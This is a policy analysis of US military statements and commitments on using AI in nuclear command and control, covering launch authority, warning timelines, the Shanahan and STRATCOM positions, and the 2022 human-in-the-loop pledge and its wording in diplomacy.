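# US Military Statements and Plans on Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command

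## How US nuclear command works and where AI could enter

Senior US military officials expect artificial intelligence (AI) to assist in the command of nuclear forces, and they say that humans will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) is the military command responsible for nuclear operations. Its commander at the time, General Anthony J. Cotton, wrote in a March 2025 statement to the Senate that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority (Cotton 2025, *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*). What such a statement covers depends on how nuclear command works: who decides, what that person learns beforehand, and how many minutes they have to decide. It also depends on what the speaker means by AI, a term that officials apply to several different kinds of software.

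### Who can order a launch

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. Advisers can make recommendations, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, and officers must transmit it and carry it out, according to the Congressional Research Service. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. He would join a conference, help authenticate the order and make sure the president understood its implications. Officers are required to obey only lawful orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and perhaps a changed order more often than to a refusal.

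The legal basis for the president's sole authority is less settled than the practice. The Congressional Research Service treats the authority as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* attributes it largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first put in writing in 1948. Military leaders do not dispute the president's authority. When senators asked Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, the nominee to succeed Cotton, whether the president should hold it alone, he answered only "Yes" (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*).

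Because the president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, no other official can veto the order after spotting an error in the briefing. The decision depends on one person's judgement, which any software used to prepare the briefing, including AI, could influence.

### NC2, NC3 and the five functions

Official statements on the subject use two similar abbreviations. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the 2020 handbook on nuclear matters from the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025), defines nuclear command and control (NC2) as the president's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear weapon operations. It defines nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as the people, procedures, facilities, equipment and networks that make this possible. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the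 first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). A president who picks a strike option is exercising NC2, while the satellite that detected the missile, the telephone circuit and the aircraft that relays the order are all parts of NC3.

NC3 is large, and much of it is old. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on NC3 cites estimates of up to 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Pentagon is replacing many of them, which is a good part of why the question of AI comes up now. The Congressional Budget Office expects upkeep and modernisation to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

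The military divides the work into five functions, which Shanahan defines from Air Force doctrine:

| Function | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces |
| Planning | Developing and modifying plans for the use of nuclear weapons |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and sharing information on forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and world events |
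| Decision-making | Assessing, reviewing and consulting on the use of nuclear weapons |
| Force direction | Implementing decisions to execute or terminate nuclear operations, or to destroy or disable weapons |

Shanahan lists these as functions of NC2, while the Department of Defense lists them as functions NC3 performs. The difference is mostly in wording, and the U.S. Air Force avoids it in an instruction by calling them functions that NC3 systems enable.

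AI could enter at any of the five functions. The fear of a machine that launches missiles concerns force direction, and perhaps decision-making. Planners, maintenance crews and intelligence analysts work every day, long before a crisis, and a president in a hurry would probably choose from options that planners had already prepared. Software that helped select targets for one of those options would have influenced the president's decision even if nobody used it during the crisis.

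STRATCOM uses a coarser scheme for NC3, which it calls "Detect, Decide, Direct." As Cotton described it, Detect covers the radars, satellites and intelligence sources that give warning, assess an attack and report the status of friendly forces. Decide covers a mix of ground, air and space systems meant to give the president, advisers and commanders enough time to consider their options. Direct covers the systems that carry the president's decision to the forces under all conditions. Planning and most of force management have no obvious place in the scheme. Because Decide is so broad, an official who promises AI for it may mean better conferencing or software that ranks strike options.

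### One warning, from sensor to launch crew

Land-based missiles launched from Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service, and missiles from a submarine nearer the coast might take half that time.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines, and ground-based coastal radars watch for missiles from submarines, as the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the arrangement for the Minuteman missile. The Department of Defense divides what follows into four steps:

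1. Surveillance: sensors around the world detect, identify and report an event.
2. Correlation: the warning system combines the sensor data with intelligence and interprets them.
3. Warning: automated displays show the event, and staff hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to confirm that the information is valid.
4. Assessment: commanders judge how likely it is that an attack is in progress.

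The commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada, makes this judgement for an attack on North America. The system looks for two independent sources using different physical principles, typically an infrared satellite and a radar, so that a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. If a single AI model merged both data streams before anyone looked at them, a fault in the model could affect both at once, and the person confirming the result would have less to check it against.

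The assessment then goes to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in an emergency conference, where military leaders explain the options. An aide who stays close to the president carries a satchel called the "football," which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president may choose one of these plans or, if time allows, ask STRATCOM for an alternative. The president then reads codes from a card called the "biscuit" to prove their identity. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order goes to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, and STRATCOM prepares the weapons.

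In a Minuteman control centre, the crew would hear an alarm and then a coded message over loudspeakers. They would verify the message and unlock a small red safe above the deputy commander's panel. In the older Minuteman II system, the launch sequence took under five minutes, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*.

A president would have little time to decide whether to launch before incoming missiles arrived. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research and advocacy group, puts the launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles. If the incoming missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, that leaves 28 minutes for detection, assessment, the conference and the decision before a land-based launch, or 18 before a submarine launch. If a submarine missile arrives in 15 minutes, a land-based response leaves 13. The time is shorter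 still if the US missiles must also be well clear of their bases by then. A 1975 RAND report, which the National Security Archive (2019) has published, gave Minuteman missiles about seven minutes from the president's decision to high altitude, which would reduce the 13 minutes to eight. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

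These figures apply to one scenario, launch under attack, in which the United States fires its land-based missiles after enemy missiles have launched but before they land. Records at the National Security Archive show that this option entered US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. A president does not have to use it and could wait to respond, because bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines may well survive a first strike. A president could also consider using nuclear weapons first in a conventional war, when no nuclear missiles are on their way. Shanahan notes that in some scenarios leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate.

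The time pressure that officials cite as a reason for using AI is real, but only in some cases. In the ten-minute case, AI could do little except process sensor data and speed up the briefing, and there would be little time for anyone to check its work. Given ten days, analysts could use it to summarise intelligence, estimate an adversary's intentions or draft options. They could also check the results, provided they knew which parts of their material came from software. Even without AI, acting faster can mean accepting more risk of error. The Nautilus Institute (2026) studied a redacted STRATCOM instruction on missile warning and found that the doctrine for regional warning accepts possible false warnings in exchange for time to alert.

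### What officials may mean by "AI"

The oldest candidate is rule-based automation, in which a programmer writes out what the software should do. For example, a display might flag a track when a sensor reading crosses a set threshold. Warning systems have long relied on this kind of automation. Engineers can read and test the rules, but the rules will fail in cases their writers did not foresee.

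With machine learning, developers fit the software's behaviour to data. They might train a classifier on thousands of recorded examples to tell a missile's exhaust from a fire or a reflection. The classifier can find patterns that nobody would have thought to write down, but there may be no readable rule behind a given answer, and its accuracy on an event unlike anything in its training data is hard to know in advance. This matters because the field has so few real cases. Shanahan points out that nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, and that leaders have seriously considered using them in relatively few crises.

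Generative language models, the type behind ChatGPT, use machine learning to produce text. They could summarise reports or draft a list of options, but they can also produce false content in a confident tone, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* calls confabulation. In September 2025 Shanahan judged even the most advanced models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions.

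Shanahan describes AI agents as software that perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and takes actions to reach a goal, sometimes across several networks and without a person directing each move. A language model might draft a message for an officer to send, whereas an agent with the right access could send it. Shanahan thinks it will be much harder to enforce limits on what agents do than to give them a task.

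Officials often say "AI" without specifying any of this, which confuses even specialists. Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. The Federation of American Scientists has written that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. Six months before Shanahan's article appeared, Cotton had told the Senate of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture." That testimony makes Shanahan's claim hard to defend if read literally. The three statements are consistent only if he meant something narrower than the other two did, perhaps advanced models with a direct part in the formal process.

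The phrase "human in the loop" is also used loosely. A human is in the loop when a system cannot complete a given action until a person acts, and on the loop when the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can step in. If warning software had to wait for an officer's confirmation before alerting the president's conference, the officer would be in the loop. If it sent the alert unless the officer stopped it within 30 seconds, the officer would be on the loop.

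Both phrases are incomplete unless the speaker specifies which action they apply to. A human can be in the loop for the launch order while software filters the sensor data beforehand with no human in the loop. For this reason, the 2022 US pledge to keep a human in the loop covers actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as the launch order. Formally keeping a human in the loop also does not guarantee that the human makes the decision. The Federation of American Scientists warns that people who defer too readily to a machine, a tendency called automation bias, can end up merely observing the decision instead of making it, even though their job description stays the same.

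### Who speaks, and how much it counts

The STRATCOM commander is the officer quoted most often on this subject, with reason. The commander develops the operational requirements for nuclear forces and NC3 and is an essential participant in nuclear command and control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on STRATCOM. As the department's NC3 Enterprise Lead, the commander also gives the armed services guidance and engineering standards. But STRATCOM does not buy the systems. The services and defence agencies provide them, as Correll explained to senators, and the under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment oversees the money. Correll did not want STRATCOM's NC3 centre to have its own purchasing power. If the command and a service disagree about a system, the dispute can go to a council of senior officials and finally to the deputy secretary.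 A STRATCOM commander's statement about what AI "will" do is therefore a serious declaration of intent, but other people have to fund and build the system.

Service officers know more about particular equipment. The head of Air Force Global Strike Command is responsible for two of the three legs of the nuclear force and, by Correll's count, 68 per cent of the nuclear command and control systems. Such an officer can say with authority what a new terminal or aircraft will contain, but cannot decide what role the nation allows AI in a nuclear decision. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is responsible for testing and assuring AI. It has no seat on the Nuclear Weapons Council, the joint body of the Defense and Energy departments that coordinates nuclear weapons matters. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed giving it one.

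Civilians set the policy. The under secretary of defense for policy leads work on guidance for the use of nuclear weapons, and the president's directives are the authoritative source of requirements for NC3. Retired officers such as Shanahan have long experience and can speak more freely than any of these people, but their statements don't commit the government to anything.

The form of a statement matters as much as the speaker. Remarks at a conference or to a reporter carry the least weight. After taking command, Correll said that the task was to shape AI's integration in a way that "preserves human judgment" (GovCIO Media, *Stratcom Commander*). This states an aim but doesn't rule out any particular system. Testimony carries more weight because officers prepare the written version in advance and members of Congress can hold them to it, but it doesn't bind a successor.

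Official documents differ in authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2020) describe their doctrine on nuclear operations as official advice and leave a commander's judgement "paramount in all situations." Presidential directives and the defence secretary's guidance rank above it. The Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic Pentagon document, states the policy in public, and the 2022 pledge comes from one of these reviews. A later administration can replace any of these documents without congressional approval.

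Law ranks highest because changing it takes a new act of Congress, normally with the president's signature. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards," but the Congressional Research Service describes that provision as a policy statement.

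## Officials who wanted AI kept out, 2019–2021

Jack Shanahan, one of the Pentagon's keenest advocates of AI, made the clearest official objection to its use in nuclear command. In September 2019, when he was a lieutenant general and director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), he said that nuclear command and control was the one area of defence where he hesitated to use the technology. He rejected automated launch outright. It is much less clear whether he also wanted AI kept out of the sensors, radios and displays that serve the president. The head of STRATCOM and the director of its NC3 office both expected to use AI in a supporting role.

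### Shanahan at Georgetown

On 25 September, Jason Matheny interviewed Shanahan on stage at Georgetown University's Kalaris Intelligence Conference. Matheny directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown research centre that helped organise the event. JAIC had existed only since 2018. According to *Real Minds Gather to Discuss Artificial Intelligence at the Kalaris Intelligence Conference* (Georgetown Security Studies Review, 2019), Shanahan called it "AI Now" because its job was to get existing AI into use quickly while other offices worked on "AI Next." Six months earlier, he had told senators that AI could "positively transform every corner of the Department" (Shanahan, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, 2019).

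At Georgetown he said that the audience would find "no stronger proponent" of AI across the department, but that nuclear command and control was "one area where I pause," according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*. His reasons were that using nuclear weapons was "the ultimate human decision that needs to be made," and that the technology was immature, so the department needed "a lot of time to test and evaluate." He had also read Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, and immediately answered "No. We do not" to its proposal, made that August, for an automated nuclear response.

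Breaking Defense reported only that JAIC had no part in the coming modernisation of NC3, and did not quote Shanahan on the subject. JAIC's absence reflects the division of labour in the Pentagon more than policy. Shanahan had told the senators that JAIC would coordinate the department's AI projects above $15 million a year, but would not control how the armed services carried out their own projects or spent their money. His pause could therefore hold back JAIC but not stop the Air Force or the Navy from putting machine learning into a nuclear system.

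JAIC began with predicting helicopter breakdowns and mapping natural disasters, where mistakes would do less harm, and planned to move on to intelligence analysis and targeting in 2020. By December 2019 it was also trying to speed up calls for artillery fire. Groll (2019), in *The Pentagon's AI Chief Prepares for Battle*, reported that Shanahan counted this among the "lower consequence missions." Since 155-mm shells kill people, the label suggests that he ranked nuclear weapons much higher in consequence.

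### How much he ruled out

Breaking Defense's headline was "No AI For Nuclear Command & Control," but the line beneath it was narrower, saying that JAIC "won't automate nuclear response." Unlike the headline, the narrower position would allow the Navy to use machine learning to clean up a noisy radio signal to a submarine. It would also allow the use of AI to draft the president's strike options.

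Shanahan's quoted words do not support the headline. He said "pause," and asking for time to test a technology makes little sense if he would reject it whatever the results. The reporter also paraphrases him as saying that nuclear launch controls are the last thing he would integrate with AI, but even the paraphrase puts them last rather than ruling them out.

He objected to more than machines launching missiles. He rejected the dead hand without mentioning testing, so his worry about immature technology must have applied to something else, presumably AI that would assist with nuclear command while people kept the decision. He told the same audience that AI could help people make "more informed judgments about what might be happening" in a war, but he was talking about avoiding civilian casualties, and Breaking Defense does not report him extending the point to nuclear weapons.

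He seems to have meant that he would never accept automated launch and was not yet ready for AI elsewhere in nuclear command. He did not address the supporting equipment. Strictly, "nuclear command and control" means NC2 and excludes the NC3 equipment, but he may not have been using the term so precisely in a live interview.

He did not ask for a ban either, so his caution about nuclear command was a professional judgement that his successor could drop. He told the audience that he disliked the term "arms control" for AI, which he regarded as largely a commercial technology, and preferred to start with international rules and norms of behaviour.

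Much of this depends on which quotations one reporter chose. CSET listed seven news stories about the conference, and only one has nuclear command in its title. The summary in Georgetown Security Studies Review discusses the same interview at some length, but it mostly covers data and office culture and omits the nuclear remarks.

### What STRATCOM's leaders said

General John Hyten, who commanded STRATCOM until November 2019, had far more influence over NC3 than Shanahan did, and he had already welcomed AI. An interviewer asked him, probably in April 2018, how AI would affect the next generation of NC3, whose operational requirements he had just sent to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. "I think AI can play an important part," Hyten replied, according to Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM's Hyten On B-21, Columbia Class, NC3*. But he immediately added that the nuclear enterprise needed humans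 in the loop at "critical points," because "there can be no mistakes and somebody has to check."

"In the loop" was the stricter of the two phrases then in use. Breaking Defense noted that Pentagon policy allowed for humans either in or on the loop, and by the time of Shanahan's interview the outlet was describing "on the loop" as the standard Pentagon term for AI and weapons. Hyten did not list his critical points, but he said that his first thought on receiving a missile alert was whether it was valid, and that this was why people staffed the radars and missile operations centres. He evidently wanted human checks near the sensors as well as at the moment of decision.

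Hyten also presented AI as a threat in his February 2019 testimony, listing it with quantum computing and hypersonic weapons among the technologies that China was pursuing (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2019).

The clearest contradiction of the "No AI" headline came from Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, the first director of STRATCOM's NC3 Enterprise Center, which oversees requirements and engineering for the whole system. Sometime between the centre's creation around the start of 2019 and her departure about a year later, she told Inside Defense that the centre aimed to use machine learning and AI to move information more efficiently between decision-makers, warfighters and weapon systems. She said algorithms would not be able to make decisions or execute the nuclear mission. She also said publicly that the centre needed to recruit AI and machine-learning scientists. At about the time Shanahan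 was urging delay, she held much the same position that STRATCOM would take in the 2020s.

The position of Admiral Charles Richard, who succeeded Hyten, is less clear. He talked often about replacing NC3, which he called a "patchwork" in remarks that the Department of Defense reported in 2020. He did not mention AI when he discussed the subject in U.S. Strategic Command's *Interview with Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies Web Series* (2020). The following January, in U.S. Strategic Command's *Interview with the Defense Writers Group* (2021), he said the first stage of the new system would bring a better position in space, stronger protection against cyber and cryptographic threats, fewer outdated components and some ability to reconfigure the network on the fly. He did not mention AI there either, but he said he could not give the full list of improvements in public.

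Richard's silence on AI doesn't show that he opposed it, because his interviewers asked about submarines, bombers, hacking and arms treaties. The Pentagon was then planning a single command network for all its conventional forces, and in the U.S. Strategic Command interview Richard said he expected a high degree of integration between that network and the new NC3, though "not 100 percent." If the two share equipment, any AI that the services adopt for conventional war could reach nuclear command without anyone deciding to put it there.

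### The argument for exclusion

None of these officials set out a full argument for keeping AI away from nuclear command, but their remarks supply most of one.

The argument for keeping AI out of nuclear command begins with the consequences of an error. Developers usually improve software by releasing it, watching it fail and fixing it. That works when a failure means an unnecessary engine inspection, but nobody could learn from a mistaken nuclear launch and do better next time. Richard cited these stakes when he argued for keeping some equipment that serves only nuclear command, and the same reasoning supports a higher standard for new software.

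A model for detecting nuclear attacks would also lack real training data. Shanahan told the Georgetown audience that finding, cleaning and labelling data made up 80 per cent of the challenge of training the department's models. JAIC started with the H-60 helicopter partly because mechanics had enough records of both failed and working engines to train a model. No such records exist for a nuclear missile attack on the United States. Developers can simulate one, but a model trained on simulations learns what their designers expected an attack to look like, and a real enemy would have good reason to attack differently.

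The same shortage makes testing hard. To be 95 per cent confident that a system errs in fewer than one case in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent, realistic trials without an error. Testers have no real positive cases for a system that judges whether a nuclear attack is under way. Shanahan expected the Pentagon to learn what AI could do through experiments, modelling, simulation and wargames, as it had with earlier technology, but for detecting a nuclear attack, nearly all the evidence would have to come from simulations and games.

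Shanahan described AI as immature, which suggests that the problems will be fixed with time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) is less hopeful, saying that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning. If so, a pause for testing might last indefinitely.

Scarce data is a stronger argument against using machine learning for some functions than for others. Missile launches are common, and Hyten's alerts included many smaller rockets fired in the Middle East and elsewhere, so software that only has to recognise a launch can learn from real examples. Data on communications equipment is even easier to get, since, as Richard said of his NC3 systems, "we run these things every day and we test them all the time." There is no comparable data for training or testing software to judge whether an attack is in progress or what an enemy leader intends. The lack of data is therefore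 a good reason to keep machine learning out of attack assessment and advice to the president, but a weak one for keeping it out of equipment such as radio receivers.

### Reiner and Wehsener's reply

Philip Reiner, a former Pentagon and National Security Council official, and Alexa Wehsener, a research analyst, made a similar distinction six weeks after the Georgetown conference. Both worked at the think tank Technology for Global Security. *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (Reiner and Wehsener 2019) responded to the dead hand proposal and did not mention Shanahan. They too rejected automated launch, but they objected to people whose whole answer was "just don't." They argued that AI of various kinds had been part of American NC3 since the Cold War, so the useful questions were where to add more, how much, and at what risk.

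They identified 99 NC3 systems from unclassified sources and, after interviewing specialists in AI and in NC3, estimated that about 39 per cent might plausibly use deep learning, the kind of machine learning that relies on many-layered neural networks. Most of these systems did routine work such as signal processing, frequency modulation, and voice and data links, including parts of the radio room on submarines. Elsewhere in the enterprise, they thought AI might help to spot false alarms, notice unusual activity and improve decision aids.

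From this they estimated that more than 93 systems could end up using deep learning. The figure is less certain than it looks, because it appears to come from applying 39 per cent to 240, the highest estimate they cite for the size of the enterprise. Richard's count of 204 systems would give about 80, and their lowest estimate, 107, would give about 42. The method also assumes that the systems outsiders can identify resemble the ones they cannot. They called the use of deep learning in these systems only "plausible", and none of the designers they had spoken to had said that they intended to use it there.

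Reiner and Wehsener took the dangers seriously. "Do-overs are not acceptable," they wrote, and they worried in particular about errors that build up as one system feeds another. For example, if ten systems in a chain are each right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors and nothing downstream to catch a mistake, the whole chain is right only about 90 per cent of the time. NC3 does have cross-checks, but they help less if several systems learned from the same flawed data. Reiner and Wehsener also asked whether anyone could properly verify software whose reasoning its own developers could not explain, but left the question open.

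Reiner and Wehsener were closer to Shanahan than the headlines suggest. All three wanted rigorous testing and a human to make the decision, but they disagreed about timing. Shanahan was content to leave nuclear command until late, while Reiner and Wehsener thought the sorting had to start at once, because old equipment was wearing out and defence contractors tend to integrate whatever they can. Reiner and Wehsener had the stronger argument on timing, since JAIC had no role in the modernisation and STRATCOM's NC3 office was already looking for AI specialists.

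### The 2021 commission

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise on AI and national security, formally recommended in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that the United States publicly declare that only people, not AI systems, may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commission wanted the next Nuclear Posture Review to include the declaration and Washington to press Russia, China and other nuclear states for similar ones. It saw this as a restatement of existing US policy, which already required the president's explicit authorisation.

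The commission hoped for a benefit mainly abroad. Rivals might worry less about a surprise AI-enabled strike, and they would have less reason to automate their own forces. The commission conceded that no one could verify such promises but thought they could still help, and it compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. The comparison is slightly inaccurate, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so a promise that nobody can check achieves very little. The commission described something closer to an assurance game, in which each side would rather hold back if it believes the other will too, so promises can do some good. They would do less with a government that trusts machines more than its own officers to carry out a launch order, a possibility the commission acknowledged in a footnote.

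Arms control specialists had asked for more in November 2020, when a group of them told commission representatives that humans should control all decisions involving nuclear weapons and that command systems should contain automated "tripwires" to block any escalation a human had not approved. Klare (2021) reported in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* that the commission took up all their recommendations "in one form or another." This is a generous reading, because the chapter's five recommendations include the talks with Russia and China about AI and crisis stability that the specialists wanted, but no tripwires. The commitment on human control also covers only the authorisation of nuclear use, rather than all decisions involving nuclear weapons.

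In another footnote, on the rest of nuclear command, NSCAI wrote that AI "should assist" with early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors. It said that combining the data could confirm what a single sensor had picked up and perhaps eliminate false detections. It did not discuss the chance that one model processing both the satellite and the radar data could introduce the same error into both.

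## The human-control pledge and how its wording has changed

NSCAI had asked for a public commitment in the next Nuclear Posture Review. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), published that October, promises to keep a human involved in preparing the president's decisions on nuclear use and in carrying them out. This goes further than NSCAI's request, but the review does not mention AI. Officials have since applied the promise to AI, agreed to a much narrower version with China, and reworded it in testimony to Congress. The Trump administration appears not to have withdrawn the promise. It also does not seem to have repeated it in a published nuclear policy document, so the evidence that the promise still holds comes mainly from STRATCOM's commanders.

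### What the 2022 pledge covers

The pledge, a single sentence, commits the United States, "in all cases," to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. It assumes that the president decides and covers the work that other people and machines do before and after the decision.

The pledge comes at the end of a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised launches. The Pentagon argues there that US land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert, that several layers of control protect them, and that the United States can launch while under attack but does not rely on doing so. In that context, the pledge is one more safeguard against a launch by mistake. It applies to any technology, whether a neural network or a mechanical timer, so nobody can escape it by arguing that a system is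 not really AI. But it gives designers no guidance on problems specific to machine learning, such as unpredictable errors on unfamiliar data.

The pledge does not keep AI out of nuclear command. The same review lists "advanced decision support technology" as one way to protect the next NC3 system from threats. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that AI could strengthen human control over nuclear weapons in some settings.

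The word "informing" extends the pledge beyond carrying out the president's orders. The review lists five essential functions for nuclear command: detecting and characterising an attack, adaptive planning, decision-making conferences, receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing and directing forces. "Executing" covers the last two, while "informing" covers warning and the conferences, and probably the planning that produces the president's options. The pledge therefore applies to software that judges whether a radar track is a missile, even though that software is not connected to launch controls.

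The pledge's wording may also cover systems outside NC3, since it is not limited to NC3 equipment. Shanahan warned in 2025 that intelligence and conventional military systems outside NC3 would shape nuclear decisions, perhaps without the decision-makers knowing AI was involved. If an intelligence agency used a language model to summarise a rival's troop movements for the president's daily briefing, and the president later relied on that summary in a nuclear crisis, the model would have helped to inform the decision.

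Whether the pledge would cover that summary depends on the meaning of "critical," which the review does not define. An action might count as critical only if the president could not have decided without it. By that test, neither the satellite nor the radar in a two-sensor warning system is critical, because the other would still give warning, so the pledge covers less as the Pentagon builds more backups. Alternatively, an action might count as critical if an error in it could change the decision. That test would cover both sensors and much intelligence work. It fits the paragraph better, because the Pentagon describes its safeguards there as preventing "misinformed, accidental, or unauthorized launch," and a single faulty input can misinform a president even when other inputs exist. But a programme office that wanted to automate a task could defend the narrower test without contradicting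 the review.

"In the loop" requires the system to wait for a person, but it sets no standard for what the person must understand or how long they have. An officer who sees only the software's conclusion and presses "confirm" after four seconds would still be in the loop. The review says the president is to have "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action," and that time for full deliberation is expected in the most plausible scenarios. It makes no similar commitment for the officer who validates the warning. It also doesn't specify who the human should be, so a junior operator would satisfy the wording as well as a general.

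Taken literally, the pledge may also be impossible to keep. Warning software might discard a faint infrared signal as sunlight reflecting off a cloud, without any officer seeing it. If the signal came from a missile, discarding it was an action critical to informing the president. But sensors produce far more data than people can check, so no one could approve every discarded signal. In practice, people can only choose the filters and thresholds in advance, test them and monitor how they perform. That arrangement is reasonable, but it does not keep a human in the loop for each action.

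The pledge's inclusion of decisions to "terminate" nuclear use makes more sense if an enemy might forge the signal to stop. Although an automatic stop seems safer than an automatic start, a system that halted US strikes by itself when it detected a ceasefire message would give an adversary a strong reason to fake one.

Researchers have mostly criticised "in the loop" for being vague. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), proposes that governments go beyond the phrase and discuss exactly how much human control they require. Seven months later, SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found that states still had no shared understanding of "human-in-the-loop," "human-on-the-loop" or "meaningful human control."

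An article in War on the Rocks goes further, arguing that AI could cause escalation whether or not a human remains in the loop, because it can process information faster than people can supervise it and errors can spread unnoticed. It proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. Such a limit would usefully cover the whole system, including the people in it, but with so few realistic trials, it would be very hard to show that a system met it. A numerical limit could help engineers compare designs, but I doubt a president could use it to determine that a particular design was safe.

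### The same words in diplomacy

Three months before the review, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made a version of the pledge in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper they submitted to a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised "human control and involvement" for any action "critical to informing and executing" a government's decisions "concerning nuclear weapons employment." They called this "long-standing policy" and did not mention AI.

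The allied working paper and the review share the phrase "critical to informing and executing," but they describe the human's role differently. The working paper's "control" sounds stronger than the review's "in the loop" because it implies a power to direct what happens. It is also vaguer, because "in the loop" identifies a point where the system must stop and wait. The working paper covers decisions "concerning" nuclear use, which could include an order to raise the alert level of bombers, while the review refers only to starting and ending nuclear use.

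In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the State Department released a draft political declaration on military AI and autonomy, with about a dozen practices that it wanted other governments to adopt. One was to maintain human control and involvement in nuclear decisions, in the same terms as the allied working paper. A government could use AI throughout its warning system and still comply with this clause, provided that people kept control. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* overstated the clause, much as the 2019 headline about Shanahan overstated his position, by describing it as an attempt to keep AI out of nuclear employment entirely.

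The final declaration of November 2023 has no nuclear clause. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributes the deletion to other signatories, many of which feared that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would lend them legitimacy. No country had publicly joined the United States in endorsing the draft, but more than 50 had endorsed the revised text by March 2024. On this account, the clause was removed to win wider support, and its removal is little evidence of Washington's own view. Depp expected the deletion to make little difference to US policy, because the Nuclear Posture Review still contained the commitment, but thought the clause might have bound other nuclear states. Depp wanted the United States to raise the commitment with the other permanent members of the Security Council, and to seek similar commitments from India, Pakistan and Israel, none of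 which had made a statement on the subject.

Even without the clause, the declaration bears on nuclear command. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that it covers decision support and the fusion of surveillance data as well as weapons. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped develop the declaration. Under the declaration, governments should train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias, test the system throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials should oversee the development of high-consequence applications. All of these provisions would apply to software for assessing a nuclear attack.

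The declaration therefore calls for users to understand the system, which the 2022 pledge leaves out, but it does not require a system to wait for a person. A government that followed both would have an operator who must act before the system proceeds and who knows when to distrust it. Neither document is legally binding, and the declaration's standards are loose. Training must leave users with "sufficient" understanding and testing must be "appropriate," but each government decides what those words mean.

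In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China reached a narrower understanding in Lima. The Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025) summarizes it as maintaining "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." This wording does not cover "informing and executing" the decision, as the earlier wording did. A government could still comply if software decided whether an attack was under way, a leader approved the response, and machines transmitted the order.

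Shanahan cites the understanding as evidence of a growing, non-binding international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of launches. That consensus is broader than the promise the Future of Life Institute describes. The difference matters for a system that takes over after a leader has approved a strike. The narrower wording may have been all that the two governments could agree on, and it is easy to understand, but compliance would still be hard to check. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes verifying limits on nuclear AI as a daunting problem even with highly intrusive inspections. An inspector might confirm that a launch required a person's approval, but would struggle to determine how much that person relied on software.

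### From a launch safeguard to an AI policy

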